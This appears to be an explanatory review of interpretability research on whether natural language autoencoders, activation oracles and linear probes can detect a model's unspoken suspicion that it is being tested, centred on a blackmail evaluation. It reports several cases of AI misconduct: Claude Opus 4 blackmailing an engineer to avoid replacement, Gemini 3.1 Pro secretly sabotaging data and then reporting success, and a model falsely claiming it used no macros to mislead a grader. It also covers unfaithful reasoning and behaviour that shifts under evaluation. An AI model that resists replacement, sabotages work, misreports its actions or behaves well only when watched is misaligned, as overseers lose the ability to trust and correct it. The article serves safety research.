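# Can verbalised explanations of model internals reveal unspoken reasoning, such as a suspicion of being tested?

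## What does it mean for a model to suspect a test without saying so?

Test-awareness, usually called evaluation awareness in the research literature, is a language model's internal recognition that it is being evaluated and not in real use. A model may state in its output that it suspects a test. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a case that is harder to check. In some runs, the output contained no such suspicion, but a tool that translates the model's internal state into English produced sentences about a test. Whether those sentences reveal unspoken reasoning depends on what a model's internal state is and how much the word "suspect" implies.

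### Between input and output

A language model turns each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of processing layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly by drawing on earlier tokens. The list at a given token and layer is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's numbers to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

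Activations can hold intermediate results that the model never writes. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a component standing for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that component and put in one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this experiment as the best available standard for claims about a model's internals, because the researchers altered the internal state and observed the resulting change in the output.

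Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. The model generates this chain of thought token by token, like any other output. Each token becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can use the text to work through intermediate steps. The chain of thought is not a direct record of the model's activations.

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls tools (for example, to open a mailbox or run code), reads what they return, and decides what to do next. The transcript is the full record of a run, including its prompts, written reasoning, tool calls, results and replies.

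### The blackmail test

Developers want to know what an agent does when it has the means to cause harm, so they test it in an invented company rather than a real one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Researchers think of a setting where a failure would do damage, write it up as a simulated deployment, run models through it with an automated auditing program, and read the transcripts. The agent's coworkers, emails and files are all invented text.

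Testing a model in a simulation works only if the model behaves there as it would outside. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists this problem among the weaknesses of current risk management.

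The best-known of the invented companies dates from May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic was testing whether the model would use the affair to avoid being replaced, and it often did. In the version Anthropic later ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer is named Kyle.

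Claude models have improved on this test since then, but a good result is hard to interpret. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the early failures mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no tools for the model to use. They also found that training on scenarios much like the test reduces bad behaviour in the test without improving results on separate audits to the same extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did not train on those scenarios, so rehearsal is a less likely explanation when it declines to blackmail Kyle. The question is then whether it declined on principle or because it recognised the test.

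*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.6 decides against blackmail and never mentions a possible safety test in its written reasoning. The researchers then applied a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one puts an activation into words and the other rebuilds the activation from those words. The resulting descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

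### Four claims in one sentence

Anyone who takes that phrase as proof that Opus 4.6 secretly knew about the test, and behaved well because of it, is making four claims:

1. Information that separates tests from real use is present in the activation. The Kyle story is suspiciously tidy, with a shutdown and a guilty secret that belong to the same man, and that tidiness has left a trace in the numbers.
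2. The model has concluded that it is in a test. It has gone from "this story is tidy" to "someone staged this to see what I do", much as Haiku 3.5 went from Dallas to Texas.
3. The conclusion affects what the model does. Opus 4.6 spares Kyle at least partly because it takes him to be fictional.
4. The tool's sentence describes the state correctly. The activation really does represent a constructed scenario, and one with the purpose of manipulating the model.

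A model can have information that distinguishes a test from real use without concluding that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues think the Claude 4 models took the blackmail prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued as AIs in such stories tend to. Such a model would have activations that mark the scene as fiction-like, and these would differ from its activations when a real user asks about taxes. It would still not have concluded that a laboratory was watching, and it might go on to blackmail someone. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that an activation encoding a prompt's artificiality, or the formatting typical of benchmarks, would vary between tests and real use just as a belief in being tested would.

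A model may also conclude that it is being tested without this changing its behaviour. Even if Opus 4.6 did decide that Kyle was invented, it might have refused to blackmail a real Kyle too. Kutasov and colleagues reduced an older Claude model's misbehaviour on tests of this kind to about zero by training it to give users thoughtful advice on ethical dilemmas, a method that doesn't require the model to recognise a test. Suspicion that a model does write down can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues found that, in a simulated research laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced a suspicion of being tested, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. Twenty runs are too few to rule out an effect, but they show that a model can voice suspicion of a test and still misbehave in it.

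Showing that something influenced a model requires a comparison. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from ordinary programming. Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the error dropped to 1 in 30, so the names had misled the model. A similar experiment for Kyle would be harder to interpret. One could rewrite the emails to look less staged, and if the model then behaved differently, the staged look would have mattered. But the staged look might affect the model in some way other than through a belief about tests, for instance by making the whole thing read like a thriller, so the experiment would not quite isolate the suspicion.

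Readings seldom state that a concept caused a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent readings from a natural language autoencoder and had it predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The readings almost always mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour. Similarly, the phrase from the Kyle transcript mentions a constructed scenario but gives no reason for the refusal.

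Finally, the tool's sentence may be inaccurate even when everything else holds. Something in the activation might be steering Opus 4.6 away from blackmail while the tool describes it wrongly. Taken alone, "designed to manipulate me" could mean that the model distrusts a character in the story, as an office worker might distrust the sender of a phishing email, or that it thinks the story itself is staged. Other readings that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues collected from the blackmail test are more explicit, and one includes the words "this is a safety evaluation context", which makes it less likely that the model only distrusts a character. This evidence isn't conclusive because, as Šekrst and Geld stress, the training of these tools rewards sentences from which the activation can be rebuilt, and a sentence can be good enough for that while being wrong about what the activation does.

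The four claims also don't quite form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. A reading could describe a suspicion perfectly even if the suspicion had no effect on the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the model's true belief can't be observed, so there is no known correct answer to check the reading against.

### Why the written reasoning can be silent

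A model that reasons in writing can still leave out something important. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains why by distinguishing two routes from a prompt to an answer. In the first, the prompt shapes the written reasoning, which then shapes the answer. In the second, the prompt affects the answer directly through the model's activations, so information can influence the answer without appearing in the text. The written reasoning may therefore look adequate even when the answer didn't depend on it.

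Researchers test for this by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers asked questions with more than one defensible answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added a cue about which side the user would prefer. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or, in identical wording, as the result of a tool call. An AI judge then checked separately whether the answer took the user's side and whether the written reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

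When their answers took the user's side, all 15 models recorded that decision less often if the cue came through a tool or if they had to infer the preference. When both conditions applied, two of the largest models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, followed the preference without recording the decision in about a quarter of cases. Poor comprehension probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers asked 11 of the models which side a cue pointed to, each was right more than 80% of the time. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

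An answer may match a preference by luck. To limit this, the researchers counted only cases where the same model took no firm side without the cue, though this probably doesn't remove every coincidence. Each model also gave a single response after a tool call that the researchers had written for it, so the experiment was much simpler than a real agent's work. It does resemble the blackmail test in one respect. In that test, the model learns about Kyle from emails, and nobody tells it that the company is fictional. If it suspects this, it has had to infer it from raw material, the kind of source for which Gema and colleagues found written reasoning to be least complete.

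Models do not always leave out what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted simpler hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. The 12 models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. Difficulty also matters. Research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model has to write out a long calculation, but it probably doesn't need to write anything to notice that a scenario looks staged, so one would expect a suspicion of being tested to be missing from its written reasoning.

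Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much either. Walden and Wanner (2026), whose results appear in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), found that models deny relying on a hint even when asked directly.

### Unverbalised and concealed

A model can leave a suspicion unsaid without lying. "Unverbalised" means only that the suspicion is absent from the model's output, including its written reasoning. Calling it "concealed" would also imply that the model left it out to keep someone from knowing about it.

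Many omissions are innocent. When Opus 4.6 writes a rhyming couplet, readings taken at the end of the first line already mention "rabbit", the word that will end the second. The model doesn't announce this plan, and there is no reason it should. It could likewise leave a suspicion about Kyle unmentioned if it would refuse to blackmail him regardless and the suspicion had no bearing on the decision. Training can also lead to innocent omissions. Šekrst and Geld point out that models learn to produce reasoning that leads to good answers, which does not require an accurate account of their internal processing. A model that was never rewarded for reporting its hunches may therefore not report them.

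A model can also conceal something from people while verbalising it in its reasoning. In one of the sabotage runs that Lynch and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly substituted zeros for the data in an experiment it objected to. Before posting its status report, it considered in its written reasoning whether to mention the zeros, decided against it, and told the team that the run had completed successfully. Under questioning, it admitted that it "actively hid" its actions. Concealing something and leaving it unverbalised are therefore different, and either can happen without the other.

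Cases are harder to judge when the evidence comes partly from readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. According to the readings, that line was a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work, but the output didn't mention a trick or a grader. The false declaration is visible in the script, so the case for deception does not depend on the readings alone. In another run, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Those readings also contained references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not earlier. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

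The Kyle transcript contains nothing like the false declaration or Gemini's deliberation. The readings, if accurate, support only the claim that the models suspected a test more often than they wrote that they did. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the tool, describes the models as believing they were being tested "more often than they let on", which sounds as if they were keeping a secret.

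## How does a natural language autoencoder turn activations into text?

Researchers have no collection of activations paired with correct English descriptions, so they can't train a translator by showing it the right answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead uses two models, one that translates an activation into English and one that translates the English back into an activation. Training rewards both models when the reconstructed activation resembles the original. Anthropic explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the quality of the reconstruction has to serve as a proxy for the description's accuracy.

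An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and then reconstruct the input from that code. The code is usually a short list of numbers, but in a natural language autoencoder it is a few paragraphs of English, which people can read.

Several researchers arrived at this idea separately. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA method during a research fellowship at Anthropic and published it with colleagues in May 2026, along with versions for three Claude models. Meanwhile, Slava Chalnev's *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* described a closely related method, built on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. Chalnev's method and the NLA method both start with supervised training, then use reinforcement learning to improve the round trip.

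### The two halves

An NLA uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which is the model under study, and its parameters stay frozen. The other two become the activation verbaliser and the activation reconstructor.

The verbaliser differs from an ordinary chat model mainly in its input. Normally, every token enters a language model as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. The prompt contains a placeholder token for the vector, and the researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation.

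Before passing an activation to the verbaliser, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale it to length 1 and then multiply it by a constant. In their open-model versions, this constant makes the activation much larger than a typical embedding. They suspect that a large vector passes through the verbaliser's early layers largely unchanged and reaches the layers where the model can interpret it, though they haven't studied the mechanism carefully.

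The verbaliser's only input is the activation at one token. When it describes an activation from the blackmail test, it has no access to the emails, Kyle's name or the model's written reasoning. A phrase such as "constructed scenario" must either reflect information in the activation or be something the verbaliser inferred from it. The verbaliser can infer a good deal because it is a complete language model. It also picks its words with some randomness, so two descriptions of the same activation can differ.

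The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off after layer *l*, the layer the original activation came from. It reads the verbaliser's text inside a short prompt asking for a summary, and it produces an activation at the prompt's last token. Šekrst and Geld explain that this activation is the state of a model that has just read a description, whereas the reconstruction should match the state of a model that was reading the original text, and that the two states lie in different regions of the same space. A learned affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a vector, moves it from the first region to the second to produce the reconstruction.

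Each NLA covers a single layer. For the three Claude models, this layer is about two-thirds of the way through the network. For the four open-weight models whose NLAs Anthropic released, it ranges from layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B to layer 53 in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*). A reading may therefore miss anything the model represents only in other layers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, addressed this by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once. They still had the reconstructor rebuild only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit.

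The copies also don't have to match the finished target exactly, which helps because a model keeps changing during training. Anthropic usually starts its NLAs from an earlier snapshot of the target Claude model. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the released NLAs to lightly retrained versions of the open-weight models, reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model.

### The score

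Write *h* for an activation, *z* for a reading of it, and AR(*z*) for the activation that the reconstructor builds from that reading. Training tries to make this quantity small:

E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the expression is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. E is an average over many activations and over the different readings the verbaliser might write for each.

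If an activation *h* had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6), and its reconstruction were (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance between them would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Both vectors here have length 1, so the squared distance depends only on the angle between them. As Blasi Núñez and colleagues note, it then equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of that angle. The cosine in this example is 0.96, which again gives 0.08. The error is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for vectors at right angles, and 4 for opposite ones.

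An error of 0.08 means little without something to compare it with, because activations in some models resemble one another far more than in others. NLA researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation, and the denominator is the error of a baseline that always returns this average. Suppose the baseline's error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15. Then the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70, which means the NLA's error is 70% lower than the baseline's. In a model whose activations have half the variance, the baseline's error would be 0.25, and the same NLA error of 0.15 would give an FVE of 0.40.

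FVE compares vectors rather than claims, as Šekrst and Geld put it, so an FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of a reading's sentences are true. It is also a poor way to rank NLAs for different models. Among the three Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training, but its readings did best on four of the five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to measure how informative readings are. They caution that differences between the models make this result hard to interpret.

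### The warm start

Plain copies of the target model can't do either job. The verbaliser has never been given a layer-*l* activation in place of a token embedding, so at first it produces nonsense. In some early experiments, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train each half separately first, on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

A warm start trains the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries written by Opus 4.5. Each summary covers a snippet of text cut off at a random point, and is paired with the target's activation at the snippet's last token. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. One snippet, a history of a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off mid-name at "the Annals of the Jos". Its summary states that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing,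 that the passage is a formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should come next. The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

To get these summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tell Opus 4.5 that a language model has to predict how the snippet continues, and ask it to focus on what that model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They wanted the verbaliser to start out close to its eventual job of describing a model's internal state. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, not the activations, so the verbaliser first learns to match each activation with Opus 4.5's guess about what a model would be thinking at that point.

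The warm start could affect what the verbaliser writes about tests. If some of the warm-start text looked staged to Opus 4.5, Opus 4.5 may have mentioned this in its summaries, and the verbaliser may have learned to write about evaluations whenever an activation comes from similar text. It is unknown whether this happened, but there was probably little opportunity for it, because about 95% of the text used for the Claude NLAs resembled the general text that models learn from before any chat training. The rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues preferred general text for the warm start partly because it contains no assistant whose thoughts Opus 4.5 could try to guess. They still expect the warm start to introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

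For *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a group in the MATS research training programme trained several NLAs on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to add this statement, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 training rounds. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of readings still mentioned the city. The researchers' explanation is that readings were limited to 150 tokens, and words about Carthage took up space without helping to reconstruct the activations.

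False summaries were much harder to get rid of. The researchers told Claude to write nonsense related to each snippet but untrue. A reconstructor trained on these summaries reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on ordinary summaries. By the end of reinforcement learning, the two complete NLAs scored almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.70. Yet when Claude Opus 4.8 checked their claims against the text, it found 0.7% plausible for the NLA that had started from nonsense and 7.6% for the ordinary one.

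Part of the explanation may be that the false summaries contained some truth. Claude usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly even when told to make everything up, and the final paragraph of a reading, which deals with the last token, accounts for most of the reconstruction quality. An NLA that started from that paragraph alone reached 0.67. The percentages also shouldn't be applied to Claude, since Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated and the NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims.

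Even so, the two kinds of result together suggest which biases would survive reinforcement learning. A remark about Carthage appears regardless of the activation, so it doesn't help the reconstructor and soon disappears. But a habit of writing "this is an evaluation" for activations from staged-looking text would help the reconstructor distinguish those activations from others, even if the target had concluded nothing about a test. Reinforcement learning would therefore be unlikely to remove it.

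### The training loop

After the warm start, the two halves train together on the reconstruction error. Each round has three steps:

1. The target processes some text and yields a batch of activations, and the verbaliser writes several readings of each one.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each reading. The training program then adjusts the reconstructor's parameters slightly to bring its output closer to the original.
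3. The program adjusts the verbaliser's parameters so that readings which led to small errors become more likely and readings which led to large errors become less likely.

The second step is ordinary regression: the reading is the input, the original activation is the correct answer, and calculus shows which way to move each parameter. This doesn't work directly for the verbaliser. Its output is a series of separate words drawn partly at random, and there is no such thing as changing "rabbit" by a thousandth to see whether the error falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser tries out readings and receives a reward for each:

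*r* = −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

For the open-weight models, the reinforcement-learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several readings of the same activation. If four readings have errors of 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20, the average is 0.15, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, with the strongest push for the readings furthest from the average. The errors don't show which words helped, so the verbaliser learns this only over a great many attempts. Bazzani and Mossing's reproduction of the method on Qwen3-8B used 256 activations per round, eight readings of each and 500 rounds, or just over a million readings.

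Fraser-Taliente and colleagues modified this basic scheme by rewarding the negative logarithm of the error rather than the negative error itself. They introduced the logarithm to cope with a few extremely long activations in Gemma 3 27B, but rescaling everything to length 1 has since removed that problem. Informal experiments suggest that training without the logarithm is slower but gives better-written readings at the same FVE.

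The second change matters more to anyone who has to read the output. It is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. At each point in a reading, the verbaliser assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty compares these probabilities with the ones that the verbaliser would have assigned just after the warm start, and it grows as the two drift apart. What the verbaliser learns to maximise is therefore

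*r* − *β* · KL(current verbaliser ‖ warm-started verbaliser)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing used 0.01. Chalnev also used a KL penalty, but measured the drift from the original language model rather than from a warm-started one.

FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated finished training with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

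A higher FVE doesn't always make an NLA more useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs repeatedly during training on tasks that resemble a safety audit or stand in for one. Scores on every task rose over the first 100 rounds. After that, some kept rising, while others levelled off or fell even though reconstruction was still improving. They suggest this may be because information more useful for rebuilding the activation replaces information useful to an auditor.

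### What keeps the text readable, and whether anything keeps it true

The loss has no term for English, so gibberish would score as well as a lucid paragraph if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from it equally well. The verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy the text that led up to the activation. It can't copy all of that text, because readings stay under 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts, but readings sometimes quote whole sentences.

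The text is readable because the warm start teaches the verbaliser to write coherent descriptions and the KL penalty discourages it from becoming less coherent. This works reasonably well but not perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily over training. The readings still kept the layout of the Opus 4.5 summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings.

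Training rewards a true statement only if it helps the reconstructor, and a false one can help too. Chalnev points out that the reward is for text that puts the reconstructing model into a state similar to the original, not for text that says what the activation means. In tests on Qwen3-8B, one description of a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob had Sarah giving away marbles. Yet when Chalnev rebuilt activations from their descriptions and looked for the closest match among 1,000 candidates, the right one came first 95.7% of the time. A description can evidently identify an activation very well even when it gets the people and objects wrong.

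Šekrst and Geld take this further with an invented reading, which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstruction, which would then be just as good whether the second half were true, false or missing. Similarly, in the phrase from the Kyle transcript, "constructed scenario" might be enough to locate the activation, in which case adding "designed to manipulate me" would not change the verbaliser's reward. Real readings may not divide so neatly, since almost any change of wording alters the reconstruction a little. But the reward depends only on the reconstruction the words produce, so it is a weak check on a claim about what the model thinks.

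To reward truth directly, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 grade each reading during the last 50 rounds of training by comparing it with the original text and several continuations. Readings became considerably more accurate about the text. However, the grading instructions neither reward nor penalise claims about the model's inner state, such as "the model suspects a test", because the judge cannot check them. Better accuracy about the text might carry over to these claims, but the added reward does not enforce this.

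### From an edited reading to a steering vector

The reconstructor is useful beyond training because it turns any text into an activation. Researchers can edit a reading, convert the edited version into an activation, and test whether the change affects the target's behaviour. This is a form of steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken something they represent.

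Fraser-Taliente and colleagues demonstrated it with the couplet in which Opus 4.6 plans its rhyme in advance. The prompt gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The researchers took the reading at the line break and rewrote it so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

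Δ = AR(edited reading) − AR(original reading)

The vector Δ points from the rabbit version towards the mouse version. Subtracting has an advantage over using the edited reconstruction by itself, because whatever both reconstructions get wrong in the same way cancels out. The researchers then rescaled Δ and added it to the real activation at the line break, and at no other token:

*h* → *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

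The number *α* sets the strength of the push relative to the length of the activation. In one steered run, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Once *α* reached 0.5, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. Some evidence favours the first suggestion. When they replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they had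 trained an NLA for the layer that earlier research had found to hold the plan.

The experiment establishes a causal link between the content of readings and the model's output, which a reconstruction score can't do. But it is stronger evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbaliser, because the researchers supplied the word "mouse". The result shows that the reconstructor can turn a text about mice into a vector that makes a model write about mice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse" wherever it could fit, without affecting any plan. They consider another of their experiments better evidence on this point. In that experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" also changed the model's choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that edits like these show that a word in a reading can designate a real state of the model. They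 consider it a separate question whether that state functions as the plan or belief that the reading describes.

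## What other methods can detect an unstated suspicion?

A researcher can't ask a natural language autoencoder a question, such as whether a model suspects a test. They can only read what the verbaliser writes and see whether the subject comes up. This is slow, because the verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for each activation. Other methods need less compute or let the researcher choose the question, but some leave more room for guessing. That is a serious problem here, because a capable language model needs only a few words of the Kyle story to guess that it comes from a safety test.

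### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A researcher could give it an activation from the blackmail test and ask, "Does the model think this is a test?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained oracles for three open-weight models and Claude Haiku 3.5.

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer under study, a placeholder token for each activation, and the question. Let *v* be an activation from the target model and *h* the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, in one of its first layers. The program replaces *h* with

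*h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Dividing *v* by its length and multiplying by the length of *h* makes the two vectors equally long, so neither dominates the other. Karvonen and colleagues also tried replacing *h* outright, as an NLA does with a token's embedding, but this made the oracle's activations grow too large during training.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions and answers.** The target model has standing instructions, for example to talk like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
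- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- **Recovering nearby text.** The oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

No example in this training comes with a known answer about what a model secretly believes, so the oracle has to generalise. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a word such as "moon" without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that obeyed a coded instruction without revealing it, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also did about as well as earlier tools at working out what kind of bad advice a model had been trained to give.

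The secret-word result is encouraging because the word appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracle couldn't have found it there. But training had put the secret into the model's parameters, so it was the same in every conversation. A suspicion about Kyle would have to form as the model read the emails, and the oracle might infer it from the same clues even if the model hadn't. Anthropic illustrates this risk with a model that has noticed several things about a user but hasn't concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to answer questions about users might draw that conclusion from the same activation, and the researcher would mistakenly attribute it to the model.

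Researchers who tried the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on safety-related tasks had mixed results at best. When they asked about the model's reasoning on a range of problems, about half the answers were too vague to be useful. They also worried about text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near an activation and answers from them. To test for this, they used neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that Qwen had written both for complete problems and for problems with a necessary fact missing. The oracle gave the same classification for both in 53 of 54 cases. This may not be entirely due to the oracle, because Qwen may not have detected that anything was missing.

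The oracle is a retrained copy of Qwen, so it also has Qwen's knowledge. When asked what Qwen was withholding about the Tiananmen Square protests, it gave relevant details, but it sometimes gave more when it received no activations. An oracle made from Claude would presumably have Claude's knowledge that an affair and an impending shutdown are standard elements of a safety test.

A second group tried to build better oracles and a set of tests for them, AObench. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half. The questions had to be hard to answer from the words of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. These questions, together with other changes such as supplying activations from five neighbouring layers, made the oracles much less vague and somewhat less prone to confabulation, but only marginally more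 capable.

They also found that the way answers were scored explained some of the earlier failures. When asked whether a response was sycophantic, the original oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%. Yet it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. Its AUC was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen sycophantic response had an 83% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, compared with 50% for guessing.

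### Prompted and unprompted readings

An oracle's answer is a prompted reading, because the researcher has already named the subject. An NLA's reading is unprompted, because the verbaliser has only a general instruction to describe a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted readings are stronger evidence. In one of their examples, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message from someone drinking vodka at three in the morning. The NLA's readings mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. It is unclear what question would have led a researcher to discover this. If someone had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, a "yes" might have been a guess prompted by the question.

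Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiments with oracles support this concern. Simple changes of wording moved the oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers caution that their training recipe was minimal and probably made both problems worse.

An unprompted mention of a "safety evaluation context" is therefore stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about testing, although the warm start trained the verbaliser on what sort of thing to mention. A missing mention is harder to interpret, because the verbaliser may leave out a suspicion when other details are more useful for reconstructing the activation. An oracle can answer the same question about every activation, which makes runs easier to compare.

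### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one chosen property in an activation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts. One prompt in each pair contained "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each pair, they subtracted the evaluator activation from the real-user activation. They then averaged the 16 differences and rescaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction *d*. The score of a new activation *a* is

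*s* = *a* · *d*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If *d* were (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) would score 2.0 and one of (1, −1) would score −0.2, so the probe would treat the second as more like an evaluation.

Heidari and colleagues tested such probes on prompts from real users and from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six open-weight models they studied, the AUC at the best layer was above 0.7. At some other layers it was below 0.5. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the AUC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to chance. Early layers have processed little beyond the words themselves, so in that model the probe may have picked up the wording of the prompts.

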